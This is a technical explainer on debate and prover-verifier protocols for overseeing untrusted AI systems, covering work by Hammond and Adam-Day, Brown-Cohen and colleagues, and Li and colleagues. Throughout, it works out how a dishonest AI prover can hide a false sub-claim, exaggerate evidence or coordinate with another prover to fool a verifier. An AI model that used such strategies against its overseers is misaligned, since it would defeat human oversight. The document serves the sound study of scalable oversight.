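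Nobody can observe the worst case directly when there are too many possible inputs to test. A problem that occurs once in a million inputs will probably be missing from a sample of a thousand, so training on average loss may never reveal it. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that minimising the average loss on a large enough sample is almost sufficient for minimising the worst-case loss if two conditions hold. The worst error in the sample must be close to the worst error overall, and the strategy with the lowest average loss must also have nearly the lowest worst-case loss on the sample. They note that these conditions can hold for regular problems but often won't for others.

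Their other approach adds an adversary who searches for difficult inputs. The verifier commits first, then the prover, and then the adversary picks one true claim and one false claim on which the verifier is most likely to be wrong. The equilibria for the verifier and prover are the same as in the worst-case game. This adversary looks for a problem, whereas the sneaky prover in the mathematics experiments is given a problem and looks for a misleading solution. The adversary must be able to produce any input and know which claims are true, which may be hard to achieve in the cases where people most need help.

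### How the follower breaks ties

When the follower has several equally good replies, Hammond and Adam-Day have the leader expect the one that is worst for the leader. One of their appendix examples instead assumes a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The 2021 theorem of Anil and colleagues works as though the prover's best reply were unique.

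In the 2021 game, the difference can determine whether the good protocol is an equilibrium. Against a perfectly sound verifier, the prover's average loss is infinite whatever it sends, so a prover that considers only this average has no reason to prefer valid proofs to nonsense. A verifier that expects the worst would expect nonsense even for true claims, so it would have no reason to commit to the good protocol. The theorem holds only if the prover compares messages separately for each input or breaks the tie by sending valid proofs. Kirchner and colleagues avoid the problem because their reward is finite for every score, so the helpful prover always gains from a better score.

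Worst-case losses can produce ties of their own. Suppose a prover with limited abilities has only two replies to a certain verifier:

| | $\epsilon_c$ | $\epsilon_s$ | Prover's loss | Verifier's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second reply | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

The prover has no preference, but the verifier's loss is four times as large with the second reply. A pessimistic leader counts this verifier's total error as 0.8 and an optimistic one as 0.2, so they may commit to different verifiers. The choice between pessimism and optimism matters more with approximate equilibria, because the leader then has to consider every reply within the prover's tolerance, not just exact ties. For safety, the pessimistic version seems better, since nobody can count on an untrusted prover to break ties helpfully.

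### Two provers with a common plan

In another version of the game, the verifier questions two provers who have the same loss and cannot talk to each other during the proof, so it can compare their answers as a detective compares the stories of suspects questioned separately. If the provers have unlimited computing power, this expands the class of problems the game can decide from PSPACE to NEXP.

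The provers can still agree in advance on a joint strategy and a shared source of random numbers, so soundness has to hold against every pair of strategies. Nash equilibrium is a poor test of that. Suppose a flawed verifier accepts a false claim only if both provers say "blue". If neither plans to say it, neither gains by saying it alone. Their strategies are then in equilibrium and the flaw stays hidden, although the provers could exploit it together.

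A leader that expects the worst equilibrium would notice this flaw, but would be too pessimistic about true claims. If both provers answer nonsense, neither can make the proof work alone, so answering nonsense is also an equilibrium. (Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty with their NEXP protocol for paid provers.) The leader might then reject a good protocol because the provers could fail to cooperate.

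Hammond and Adam-Day instead use a *correlated* equilibrium, in which players receive signals from a common random source and none gains by being the only one to depart from what its signal recommends. This condition is not enough by itself, because it only rules out gains from one player changing strategy at a time, and the provers could still both ignore "blue". In the proof, they therefore treat the two provers as one player who chooses both strategies to minimise their shared loss. This player finds the flaw when a claim is false and coordinates the answers when it is true. Under this reading, valid two-prover systems are exactly the approximate verifier-leading correlated equilibria.

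### Matching graphs and finding bugs

Hammond and Adam-Day compared the protocols on two tasks. In the first, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs of about ten nodes were identical apart from their node labels. The researchers limited the verifier's neural network so that it could not tell some pairs apart by itself. In their many-round protocol, the verifier learned to recognise matching pairs almost perfectly. The 2021 protocol, debate and the two-prover version brought no improvement.

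This task favours a verifier that can ask questions, because it can pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. A verifier that never sends a message can't use this method. The failure of debate and the two-prover version is weaker evidence about their potential, because their verifiers can use the method too, but it is harder to learn with more than one prover.

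The other task was to decide whether a Python program met its specification. For each programming problem, the researchers took two human-written solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one of them. The median bug changed seven characters. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. Over eight rounds, the researchers fine-tuned both models on earlier conversations in which the verifier had reached the right verdict.

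Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier that learned alone. The many-round protocol and its two-prover version improved accuracy the most, by about 11 percent. To estimate worst-case performance, the researchers ran each test program ten times and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. The two-prover version had the fewest.

Some of this advantage came from the training method. The lone verifier and the debate judge initially rejected too many programs, and fine-tuning only on correct verdicts made this worse. The researchers then replaced some of the verifier's verdicts with the true answer, less often as training went on. The lone verifier's accuracy rose considerably, while the protocols' accuracy changed little and sometimes fell. Every protocol, especially debate, made fewer repeated mistakes.

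In these runs, the researchers tested the verifier against the provers it trained with. Unlike in the 2021 and 2024 experiments, they did not freeze the verifier and train new provers to attack it, so the results provide little evidence about soundness against other provers. They also did not use the adversary that searches for difficult inputs, or the training methods they had described for finding Stackelberg equilibria.

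## Prover-estimator debate, where the prover commits first (2025 to 2026)

In the prover-verifier theorems, the trusted verifier must commit before the untrusted prover. Prover-estimator debate seems to reverse this order, because its guarantee holds only if the prover commits first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed it to deal with obfuscated arguments, in which a liar hides one false claim among many and neither debater can find it. They released a preprint in June 2025 and a version with a corrected definition of stability in July 2026.

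### One debate, round by round

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Everyone agrees beforehand on a rule $M$, such as "true if all the sub-claims are true" or "true if most of them are", for combining the answers to sub-claims into an answer to the claim above them. After $d$ levels of splitting, the debate reaches a claim that a person can judge directly.

Alice begins by answering the main question, yes or no, and Bob states the probability $p$ that the right answer is yes. A trusted random draw comes out "yes" with probability $p$, and Alice earns a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer. Each round then has the same steps:

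1. Alice says whether Bob's probability $p$ for the current claim is too low ($s=1$), too high ($s=-1$) or about right ($s=0$).
2. She splits the claim into $q$ sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for their answers. He can link them, for instance by saying that the second sub-claim has a 2/3 chance of being true if the first one is.
4. The protocol draws a set of answers $z$ from Bob's probabilities and applies the rule to them. Alice gains $s\,(M(z)-p)$ times the weight for that round, and Bob loses the same amount.
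5. Alice picks one sub-claim to debate next, and Bob's overall probability for it becomes the new $p$.

When no levels remain, Alice again says whether $p$ is too high or too low, and the judge decides whether the claim is true. Alice gains $s$ times the difference between the judge's answer (1 for true, 0 for false) and $p$.

Step 4 checks whether Bob's estimates agree with each other. Suppose he gives a claim a probability of 0.2, but his estimates for the sub-claims imply a probability of 0.7. Alice then gains 0.5 on average, before weighting, if she says "too low", and loses the same amount if she says "too high".

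The weights grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round, where $\rho$ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its sub-claims. With $\rho=4$ and three levels, the opening reward is 1/256, the next three rounds have weights of 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the judge's round has a weight of 1.

In earlier debate protocols, the opponent chose which claim to attack. Here Alice chooses, and Bob never has to say where a flaw is.

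### Estimating a flaw that nobody can find

Suppose Alice is the liar in the four-sub-claim game, but neither debater knows which sub-claim is false. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0. He says that exactly one sub-claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 3/4 probability of being true. These estimates are consistent because one false sub-claim is enough to make the main claim false.

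Alice now has to pick a sub-claim and say whether Bob's estimate of 3/4 is too high or too low. If the judge settled it immediately, saying "too low" would gain her 1/4 three times out of four and lose her 3/4 otherwise, which averages zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. If she repeats the trick for three levels, one of 64 claims at the bottom is false, Bob estimates 15/16 at the second level and 63/64 at the third, and Alice still gains nothing on average. Telling the truth would have gained her at least 1/256, so lying leaves her worse off even though Bob never finds the flaw.

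Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare the situation to reviewing a program change that puts all the logic into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure the code contains bugs without knowing where they are.

Bob's estimates are safe only if Alice knows no more than he does about where the flaw is. If she knew that sub-claim 2 was false, she could pick it, say "too high" and collect the full 3/4. The theorem therefore allows Bob's program to run Alice's program as often as it needs, within a size limit. Irving says in the discussion below the 2025 post that the debaters should be similar models and that Bob should be able to see Alice's thoughts or context. Irving expects that if Alice is much stronger than Bob or very different from him, she will find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

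### What an honest prover needs

An honest Alice needs an argument that is both provable and stable. Provability means that a single strategy in Alice's permitted set $\mathcal{A}$ correctly answers the main question and every sub-claim in the argument, for nearly all inputs. Alice must know the answer to anything she might have to defend, but need not write out the whole argument. With four sub-claims per claim and three levels, she writes 12 sub-claims during the debate, although the full argument has 64 claims in its bottom level alone.

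Stability limits how much the conclusion can change when Bob is slightly wrong about the sub-claims. Let $z^*$ be the correct answers, and let $D$ be any joint distribution that Bob might give. The corrected definition comes to this:

$$\Big|\Pr_{z\sim D}[M(z)=1]-M(z^*)\Big| \;\le\; \rho\,\max_i \Big|\Pr_{z\sim D}[z_i=1]-z^*_i\Big|.$$

If Bob's overall probability for each sub-claim is within 1 percentage point of the truth, his sub-claims can shift the conclusion by at most $\rho$ points, however his errors are linked. Li and colleagues identify $\rho$ with fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from query complexity.

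For example, suppose a claim counts as true if more than half of 12 studies support it, and 8 of them do. Overturning the claim requires at least two of the 8 to be wrong. If Bob wants to overturn it with probability $F$, his errors on the 8 must add up to at least $2F$, so he must be wrong by at least $F/4$ on one of them. This argument has $\rho=4$. If all 12 studies support the claim, six would have to be wrong, and $\rho$ falls to 2. An argument in which all $q$ sub-claims must be true has $\rho=q$.

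The 2025 preprint measured Bob's errors differently, using the probability of each answer conditional on the answers before it. It required that shifting all of these probabilities by less than $\epsilon$ change the conclusion by less than $\rho\epsilon$, with $\rho$ below 1. But a liar can make small conditional errors along the path that the draw usually takes and very large ones elsewhere.

Suppose Bob goes through the 8 supporting studies in order. If every earlier study has come out true, he gives the next one a 2 percent chance of being false. Once one comes out false, he says all the later ones are false too. About 85 percent of the time, no study comes out false, and Alice sees only errors of 2 points. But about 13 percent of the time, at least two studies are false and the conclusion flips. If all the conditional errors had stayed within 2 points, the conclusion would have flipped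 only about 1 percent of the time. The old definition therefore counted this argument as very sturdy, and the proof assumed that if the errors Alice saw along one path were small, the errors along the other paths were small too.

Averaged over all the paths, Bob gives the eighth study a 15 percent chance of being false, so Alice can pick that study. The corrected definition uses these averaged probabilities, known as marginals.

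It is unclear how many true claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in the 2025 preprint that a majority vote over the evidence can achieve stability if every human judgement has enough independent evidence behind it. The protocol can't check whether the evidence is independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a forum post, describes a shared blind spot that occasionally makes every piece of evidence fail at once. Each piece still has the same error rate, so checking the pieces one at a time would not expose the problem. With this construction, independence matters for safety as well as usefulness, because correlated errors can make the majority vote wrong.

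In the discussion of the 2025 post, Barnes praises the technical work but doesn't think it shows much about whether obfuscation remains a problem. In her view, the difficulty was always telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones. She also notes that the 2025 definition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof in which every step must be correct. The corrected definition allows such a proof, but Alice's guaranteed reward for it can be very small. If each claim depends on 100 sub-claims and there are two levels, $\rho$ is 100 and her guaranteed reward is one in a million.

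Provability rules out some artificial ways to achieve stability. Irving notes that one could rewrite any problem in an algebraic form with plenty of independent evidence for each claim, but Alice would not know how to answer the resulting questions.

### Why the rewards grow

Now suppose the main claim is true and an honest Alice defends it with four true sub-claims, each resting on four more, for three levels. Bob lies by giving the main claim a probability of 0. He can admit the truth about the sub-claims immediately, which exposes an inconsistency, or he can spread the lie over the next level, as in the earlier example. Each time he spreads it, his error shrinks by a factor of four and the weight grows by the same factor.

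| When Bob's estimates become correct | His error on the claim above | Weight | Alice's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First level of sub-claims | 1 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Second level | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Third level | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Never, so the judge corrects him | 1/64 | 1 | 1/64 |

Bob cannot reduce his loss by delaying. If the weights stayed the same, he could divide his error until Alice earned almost nothing for finding it.

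The same calculation works for any $\rho$-stable argument. Let $e_k$ be Bob's error on the claim under debate when $k$ levels remain. An honest Alice always picks the sub-claim on which Bob's error is largest. Stability ensures that his sub-claims can put the claim above them wrong by at most $\rho e_{k-1}$, so she expects at least $\rho^{-k}(e_k-\rho e_{k-1})$ from that round. Adding the opening reward and the judge's round gives

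$$\rho^{-(d+1)}(1-e_d)+\sum_{k=1}^{d}\rho^{-k}(e_k-\rho e_{k-1})+e_0 \;=\; \rho^{-(d+1)}+e_d\big(\rho^{-d}-\rho^{-(d+1)}\big).$$

All the errors except the initial one cancel, and the total is always at least $\rho^{-(d+1)}$, which is the completeness bound. A single honest strategy achieves this bound against every Bob, regardless of his computing power, on every input where the argument is provable and stable.

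### Building the estimator

Soundness requires an estimator that can keep a dishonest Alice's reward below that level. Bob only needs to give probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the correct ones, which he may be unable to compute.

The precise definition uses tests that take a claim, Bob's estimates and a set of answers, and output a number between −1 and 1. The answers are either the true ones or a random draw from Bob's estimates. Bob's estimates are *indistinguishable* from the truth to within $\delta$ if, for every test in a given family, the average output differs by less than $\delta$ between the two cases. Here the family is the small programs that can consult Alice. In the obfuscated argument with four sub-claims, the even split is indistinguishable from the truth because nothing Alice can compute indicates which sub-claim is false.

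Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such estimates exist by improving a bad set of estimates step by step:

1. Begin with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test that separates his estimates from the truth by at least $\delta$.
3. If there is one, shift his estimates in the direction that reduces the difference, and look again.
4. Stop when no test succeeds. The number of shifts is at most on the order of $2^q/\delta^2$.

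The finished Bob is a program that applies the stored shifts one after another. His estimates then limit Alice's reward. In the opening, her answer matches a draw from his estimate about as often as it matches the truth. In later rounds, she profits only by predicting the direction of his errors, and any reliable way of doing so would be a test that separates his estimates from the truth. Each round therefore gives her at most $2\delta$. With $A(x)$ for Alice's answer and $L(x)$ for the correct one, the soundness bound is

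$$\mathbb{E}_x[\text{Alice's reward}] \;\le\; \rho^{-(d+1)}\,\Pr_x[A(x)=L(x)] + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ collects the $\delta$ terms. The bound does not require stability or provability, so it also covers obfuscated arguments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody could carry out this construction in practice, because steps 2 and 3 need the true answers. The proof shows that a fairly small Bob exists, but real training would have to find him from the rewards alone. In the discussion of the 2025 post, Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving on scalable oversight, raises the possibility that this kind of existence result is too weak to matter in practice.

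### Why Alice has to commit first

An honest Alice can commit first, since her strategy works against every Bob. But the Bob in the soundness bound can't commit first, because the tests he has to pass use Alice's program, and her earlier choices determine which sub-claims he will face in each round.

The game is zero-sum, but commitment order still matters if the players can't randomise, as the four-sub-claim game showed. The same is true of what debaters learn in training. Suppose there are 1,000 subjects, and learning one uses nearly all of a debater's memory. Alice learns one subject and makes claims about it. If Bob has learned the same subject, he estimates every claim correctly, and she gains nothing by disputing his estimates. If he hasn't, he can only estimate 1/2 for each claim, and she gains 1/2 each time by saying whether his estimate is too high or too low.

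Alice gains 0 if she commits first, because Bob then learns the same subject, and 1/2 if Bob commits first, because she then learns a different one. Letting both commit to lotteries over subjects restores von Neumann's result, since each would choose every subject with equal probability and Alice would gain 0.4995 no matter who commits first.

A trained model is a single strategy rather than a lottery over strategies. The soundness theorem guarantees a Bob for each single Alice, but not for a lottery over many Alices when Bob can't tell which one he is facing. If it covered such lotteries, von Neumann's minimax theorem would give a single mixed Bob who does well against every Alice, and he could commit first.

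The order affects honesty as well as payoffs. Suppose Bob has learned the wrong subject and estimates 1/2 for the main question too. The opening draw then matches "yes" and "no" equally often, so Alice earns the same for a true answer as for a false one. She has a reason to answer correctly only if Bob's estimate contains some information about the truth.

### Judge, then prover, then estimator

Anil and colleagues found that a prover that leads may prefer to send messages with no information, but the follower in their game is the trusted verifier, whose verdict is the outcome. The recommendation that the prover lead in prover-estimator debate concerns a different game, where the follower is Bob, a second untrusted AI system. The judge's procedure and the payoffs are fixed first, then Alice's strategy, and then Bob's.

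Both methods therefore fix the trusted part before the prover adapts to it. Alice also can't gain Bob's cooperation by being uninformative, because his payoff is the exact opposite of hers. Users rely on her answer, and the opening reward gives her an incentive to get it right if his estimate is accurate.

Fixing the judge first helps only if the judge's standard is good. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the 2025 post, asks what happens if people consistently rate claims that sound negative as improbable. Alice could then word the sub-claims so that people's judgements contradict each other, and Bob would lose either by disagreeing with the judge or by giving inconsistent estimates. Irving replies that debate is a faster way to carry out a very large evaluation by people, so the evaluation itself must be safe. If human judgement is systematically biased, that evaluation may fail even without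 the protocol.

### A margin of 1/256

Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine the two bounds to prove that Alice is right on more than a $1-5\epsilon$ fraction of inputs in every approximate prover-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. This holds if nearly all inputs have provable, stable arguments and the equilibrium's tolerance $\alpha$ is below $\epsilon\rho^{-(d+1)}$.

Write $G$ for the guaranteed reward $\rho^{-(d+1)}$, and suppose Alice is wrong on a share $\gamma$ of inputs. Soundness and a nearly optimal Bob limit her reward to $(1-\gamma)G+\eta+\alpha$. Honesty would earn her at least $G-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ allows for the inputs that have no suitable argument. Since switching to honesty can't gain her more than $\alpha$,

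$$\gamma \;\le\; \frac{2\alpha+\eta+\lambda}{G}.$$

The two $\alpha$ terms account for $2\epsilon$, leaving $3\epsilon$ for the other terms. An honest strategy can lose about 1 on an input where its argument fails, so such inputs must be very rare for $\lambda$ to stay small compared with $G$.

With $\rho=4$, three levels and $\epsilon=0.02$, the numbers are:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Honest prover's guaranteed reward | 1/256, or about 0.0039 |
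| Reward lost by being wrong on 10% of inputs | about 0.0004 |
| Required accuracy of the equilibrium | about 0.00008 |
| Share of inputs answered correctly | more than 90% |

Alice can gain or lose nearly 1 in the judge's round alone, and the equilibrium has to be accurate to about one part in 12,800 of that amount. If the models came only within 0.002 of equilibrium, the $2\alpha$ term alone would exceed $G$, and the theorem would not rule out Alice being wrong on every input. Three more levels would shrink both the guaranteed reward and the permitted tolerance by a factor of 64.

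This reward still improves on random checking when arguments are wide. In the example with 12 studies, three levels give 1,728 claims at the bottom, but the guaranteed reward remains 1/256 because it depends on $\rho$, not on the number of studies. When all the sub-claims must be true, $\rho=q$ and the advantage disappears.

Bob also becomes expensive as the margin shrinks. In the published bound, the size of his program grows with

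$$\frac{q\,2^{2q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2},$$

where $n$ is the length of the question. Take $\eta$ to be 0.00008 as well, and use the proof's choice of $\delta=\eta/(2d+1)$. With four sub-claims per claim, the bound is then about 8 trillion times $n$, before the unstated constant. Anyone could check the 64 bottom claims directly for far less.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend the method for much longer arguments, where checking everything is infeasible. But if $\eta$ has to shrink with the guaranteed reward, then with each level the computation Bob needs grows by a factor of $\rho^2$, while the full argument grows by a factor of $q$. By this bound, Bob eventually needs less computation than checking everything would take only if $q$ is greater than $\rho^2$. With $\rho=4$, each claim would need at least 17 sub-claims, and $q\,2^{2q}$ would already be about 300 billion. A better proof might lower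 these figures, and trained models might find good estimates without a construction like this one. The theorem itself supports only a modest version of the claim that Bob needs little more computing power than Alice.

### Honest answers depend on a capable opponent

This protocol guarantees that Alice answers most questions correctly in every sufficiently accurate prover-leading equilibrium, but honesty is not a dominant strategy. Suppose the right answer to the main question is "no", but Bob gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. In the example above, Alice's average opening reward is 0.9/256 for answering "yes" and 0.1/256 for answering "no". Her answer doesn't affect the later rewards, so her best reply to this Bob is to say "yes" and then earn more by showing that his 0.9 was too high.

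The quality of Alice's answers therefore depends on the opponent she trains against. This complicates Brown-Cohen and colleagues' suggestion that Alice's average reward shows whether training has succeeded. A reward well below $G$ shows that she has not found the honest strategy, or that the questions lack suitable arguments. A reward near $G$ is good evidence of honesty if Bob is playing close to his best reply, but she could get just as much reward for wrong answers if Bob is careless.

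The soundness bound also averages over the questions used in training. In the example, Alice could be wrong about every question in a subject that makes up 9 percent of those questions and still satisfy the bound. Rerunning the debate on one of the questions she got wrong might not reveal the error, because the proof does not guarantee that Bob's estimates are good on any particular input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believed that some such averaging was necessary, but left explaining exactly why as an open problem.

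## A debate protocol in which honesty is called dominant (October 2026)

The soundness guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over the training questions, and only if Alice commits first. Li and colleagues removed both conditions in October 2026. Three of the four researchers had found and fixed the error in the earlier definition of stability, and the fourth, Jonah Brown-Cohen, had helped design the earlier protocol. They claim that the new protocol works on each individual question and that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. Their theorems support the first claim. Honesty is dominant for Alice when she has a suitable argument, but only approximately dominant for Bob.

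### The rules

Everyone agrees beforehand on a rule $M$ for combining the answers to sub-claims, on the number of levels $d$, and on a limit $\rho$ for how sensitive an argument may be to errors. Alice answers the main question. Each level then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into $q$ sub-claims and answers every one of them. Applying $M$ to her answers must give the answer she has already given for the current claim, or she loses.
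2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the result is above $\rho$, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come out of the same calculation, and the debate moves to that sub-claim.

After $d$ levels a person answers the claim that is left. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

Bob only has to understand how Alice's argument fits together. He doesn't have to decide whether anything she says is true, or even estimate how likely it is. People must be able to see that a split is valid, meaning that correct answers to the sub-claims would give the correct answer to the claim.

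Li and colleagues imagine an AI agent that has finished a research project in social science and says that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Suppose people would accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the subject were sound and supported it. Alice lists the papers and says which ones are sound and support it.

### Two programs with one answer

In the earlier example of 12 studies, the claim is true if more than half support it, and Alice says that 8 do. A set of sub-claims is a *sensitive block* if reversing all of Alice's answers in it would reverse her conclusion. Any two of the 8 studies she counts as supporting form a sensitive block, since reversing them leaves 6 out of 12, which is not a majority.

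The measure that Bob calculates is called *fractional block sensitivity*, and it is the solution to two different optimisation problems. In the first, one gives each sensitive block $B$ a weight $w_B \ge 0$ and makes the total as large as possible, but no sub-claim may belong to blocks whose weights add up to more than 1:

$$\max \sum_B w_B \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{B \ni i} w_B \le 1 \;\text{ for every sub-claim } i.$$

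In the second, one gives each sub-claim a weight $t_i \ge 0$ and makes the total as small as possible, but every sensitive block must contain a weight of at least 1:

$$\min \sum_i t_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \;\text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes these as a packing problem and a hitting problem. With the 12 studies, one packing sorts the 8 supporting studies into four pairs and gives each pair a weight of 1, for a total of 4. For the hitting problem, each of the 8 can get a weight of 1/2, because every sensitive block contains at least two of them. That total is also 4. A packing's total can never exceed that of a set of hitting weights, so both are optimal and $\rho=4$. The two optimal totals are always equal, by a standard theorem about linear programs. *Rational degree is polynomially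 related to degree* (2026) traces the notion to work published in 2013 and 2016, long before anyone applied it to debate.

Dividing each set of weights by its total turns it into a lottery. The packing weights tell a liar how to choose a sensitive block at random so that no single sub-claim is false with probability above $1/\rho$. The hitting weights tell Bob how to choose a sub-claim,

$$p_i = \frac{t_i}{\sum_j t_j},$$

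so that he lands in any given sensitive block with probability at least $1/\rho$. So $1/\rho$ is the minimax value of a game in which the liar picks a block and Bob picks a sub-claim. The four-sub-claim game is the case where all the sub-claims must be true. Each sub-claim is then a block by itself, $\rho=4$, and Bob's lottery is the even mixture. The liar's lottery is also the worst case that $\rho$-stability has to allow for in prover-estimator debate, which is why the two protocols handle the same arguments.

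Bob's best lottery may be uneven. Suppose a claim requires sub-claim $a$ and at least two of $b$, $c$ and $d$, and Alice says that all four are true. The smallest sensitive blocks are $a$ alone and any two of the others. Hitting weights of 1 for $a$ and 1/2 for each of the others add up to 2.5, the smallest possible total. Bob therefore picks $a$ 40 percent of the time and each of the others 20 percent of the time, which gives him at least a 40 percent chance of picking a false sub-claim however Alice cheats. If he picked evenly, he would miss a false $a$ 75 percent of the time.

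Li and colleagues say that Bob can compute his probabilities efficiently, but this depends on the rule. With $q$ sub-claims there can be nearly $2^q$ sensitive blocks, so a general method is practical only for small $q$. For a majority vote, the probabilities are easy to compute at any size because the supporting studies are interchangeable.

### Wide and narrow majorities

If Alice says that $m$ papers support her and it would take $k$ false ones to overturn the majority, hitting weights of $1/k$ on each of the $m$ papers give $\rho = m/k$. Li and colleagues consider a claim with two-thirds of the papers in its favour, for which $\rho=4$, as with the 12 studies. Their other case has 50 papers out of 99 in favour. A single false one would overturn the majority, so $\rho=50$, and to be certain Bob would have to check all 50. For 99 papers in general:

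| Papers in favour | False ones needed to overturn | $\rho$ | Chance that one check finds a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

With a limit of 4, Alice can base her case on 66 papers but not on 55. Li and colleagues think this restriction is natural because people's judgements are imprecise, so an argument that fails if a single judgement is wrong deserves suspicion anyway.

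### Why the protocol works

An honest Alice needs to find a way to split the question, level by level, into sub-claims that she can answer and whose correct answers never have a sensitivity above $\rho$. If she finds one, she wins with certainty. Her answers are correct and therefore consistent, Bob has no ground for an objection, and the person at the end agrees with her on whichever sub-claim Bob picks.

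This assumes that Bob can't win by raising a false objection, so somebody must be able to check his calculation. The packing problem makes this possible, because Bob can show that Alice's split is too sensitive by presenting sensitive blocks with weights that add up to more than $\rho$. He never needs more than $q$ blocks, and his objection fails if his weights fail the test.

Now suppose Alice's answer to the main question is wrong. Let $B$ be the set of sub-claims she answered wrongly at the first level.

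1. $B$ is not empty. If all her answers were correct, the rule would have given the correct conclusion, and hers is wrong.
2. $B$ is a sensitive block, because correcting every answer in it would turn her conclusion into the correct one.
3. The hitting weights in $B$ therefore add up to at least 1. Since Bob did not object, all the weights together add up to at most $\rho$.
4. So Bob picks a sub-claim in $B$ with probability at least $1/\rho$, and Alice then has to defend a wrong answer at the next level.

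The same reasoning applies at each of the $d$ levels, which gives

$$\Pr[\text{Alice loses}] \ge \rho^{-d}.$$

Bob needs only Alice's stated answers for this, since sensitivity is measured at those answers, not the true ones. The bound holds for every wrong answer to every question, however much computing power Alice has. It also covers obfuscated arguments such as the primality example, where Alice's 1,000 intervals have $\rho=1{,}000$ and Bob wins by pointing this out, without looking for the factor.

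With $\rho=4$ and three levels, one run catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/64. A judge who rejects the answer if Alice loses even once needs 293 runs for a 99 percent chance of catching a wrong answer, since $(63/64)^{293}$ is just under 0.01. Remembering earlier runs doesn't help Alice, because the bound applies to each new run regardless of earlier ones.

Whether using 293 runs saves work depends on how many sub-claims each claim has. With four, there are only 64 claims at the bottom, and a person might as well check them all. If each claim rests on 99 papers, there are 970,299. Li and colleagues mention that doubly-efficient debate could reduce the human's work here to a single question, but the debaters would then have to work through the whole argument.

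Repetition also magnifies small errors by the judge, as it did in the four-sub-claim game. If the judge's unpredictable slips make an honest Alice lose 1 percent of runs, she has about a 5 percent chance of losing none of the 293 runs. The judge could tolerate a few losses instead, but distinguishing a 1 percent loss rate from a 1.6 percent loss rate would take thousands of runs.

### Testing the word "dominant"

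Li and colleagues write that following the protocol honestly and correctly is a dominant strategy for each player. They do not mention dominance in their two main theorems, which establish the guarantees above.

Honesty is dominant for Alice because it earns her the highest payoff in the game. It weakly dominates any strategy that gives the wrong answer, because such a strategy does as well as honesty against a careless Bob but worse against one who samples properly.

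However, the condition that Alice has a suitable argument matters a good deal. Suppose the debate has one level and a limit of 4, and exactly 50 of 99 papers support a claim. The claim is true, but if Alice reports the papers correctly, she loses at once because her argument is too sensitive. If she says that 66 papers support it, she passes the test, and Bob finds one of the 16 invented supporters only 24 percent of the time. She therefore wins about three runs in four by exaggerating and none by being honest, unless she can find another argument for the claim. If only 49 papers supported the claim, it would be false, but the same exaggeration would work almost as well, since Bob would catch her 26 percent of the time. Over many runs she loses either way, so the protocol errs towards rejecting claims when the evidence is close, but here it does not make honesty the best way to play.

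Bob's sampling is not dominant because, for him, a single run resembles the four-sub-claim game. Random checking was the minimax strategy in that game, but it was not the best reply to a liar who always hides the flaw in the same place.

Repeating the debate nearly closes this gap. If Bob counts as the winner when he wins at least one of 293 runs, his sampling guarantees him a payoff of at least 0.99 against any Alice who gives a wrong answer. No other method could give him more than 1, so he can gain at most 0.01 by departing from the protocol. Li and colleagues describe Bob as winning "with overwhelming probability", which is true of the repeated game but not of a single debate.

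| Player and situation | Payoff that honest play secures | Best reply to every opponent? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, with a suitable argument | 1 | yes |
| Alice, without one | possibly 0 | no |
| Bob, facing a wrong answer, one run | 1/64 | no |
| Bob, facing a wrong answer, 293 runs | 0.99 | to within 0.01 |

Most of what people would want from the protocol doesn't require dominance for Bob. If a suitable argument exists, Alice can always win by being honest, and every wrong answer loses at least sometimes to a Bob who samples. By the reasoning used for the game with the honest row, Alice therefore answers correctly in every Nash equilibrium. The guarantees also don't depend on who commits first. Bob uses the same method whatever Alice's program is, so he could publish it in advance, whereas the estimator in the earlier protocol had to adapt to her.

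As in that game, a Bob who commits first may still have no reason to sample, since he loses to an honest Alice whatever he does. The easiest remedy is for the designers to run his method as ordinary software instead of leaving the choice to him, which they could do because the method is a fixed calculation that requires no knowledge of the subject. Alice would then know that a right answer always wins and a wrong one loses with probability at least 1/64, so telling the truth would be her only best choice.

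### A limit for black-box judgement

Li and colleagues prove that a cleverer protocol could not catch the liar much more often if people's judgement is a black box that can only be questioned. Their proof treats Bob and the judge as a single checker that sees the whole argument, can talk to Alice as much as it likes, and may ask $m$ questions about the claims at the bottom.

Assume that the sensitivity is at least $\rho$ at every split and that no two claims at the bottom ask the same question. For any such checker, there is then a second, slightly different set of human judgements that reverses the right answer to the main question but changes the checker's chance of accepting by at most $m\rho^{-d}$. A checker that is right with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ in both cases must therefore satisfy

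$$m \ge (1-2\epsilon)\,\rho^d.$$

With $\rho=4$, three levels and 99 percent reliability, this comes to at least 63 questions.

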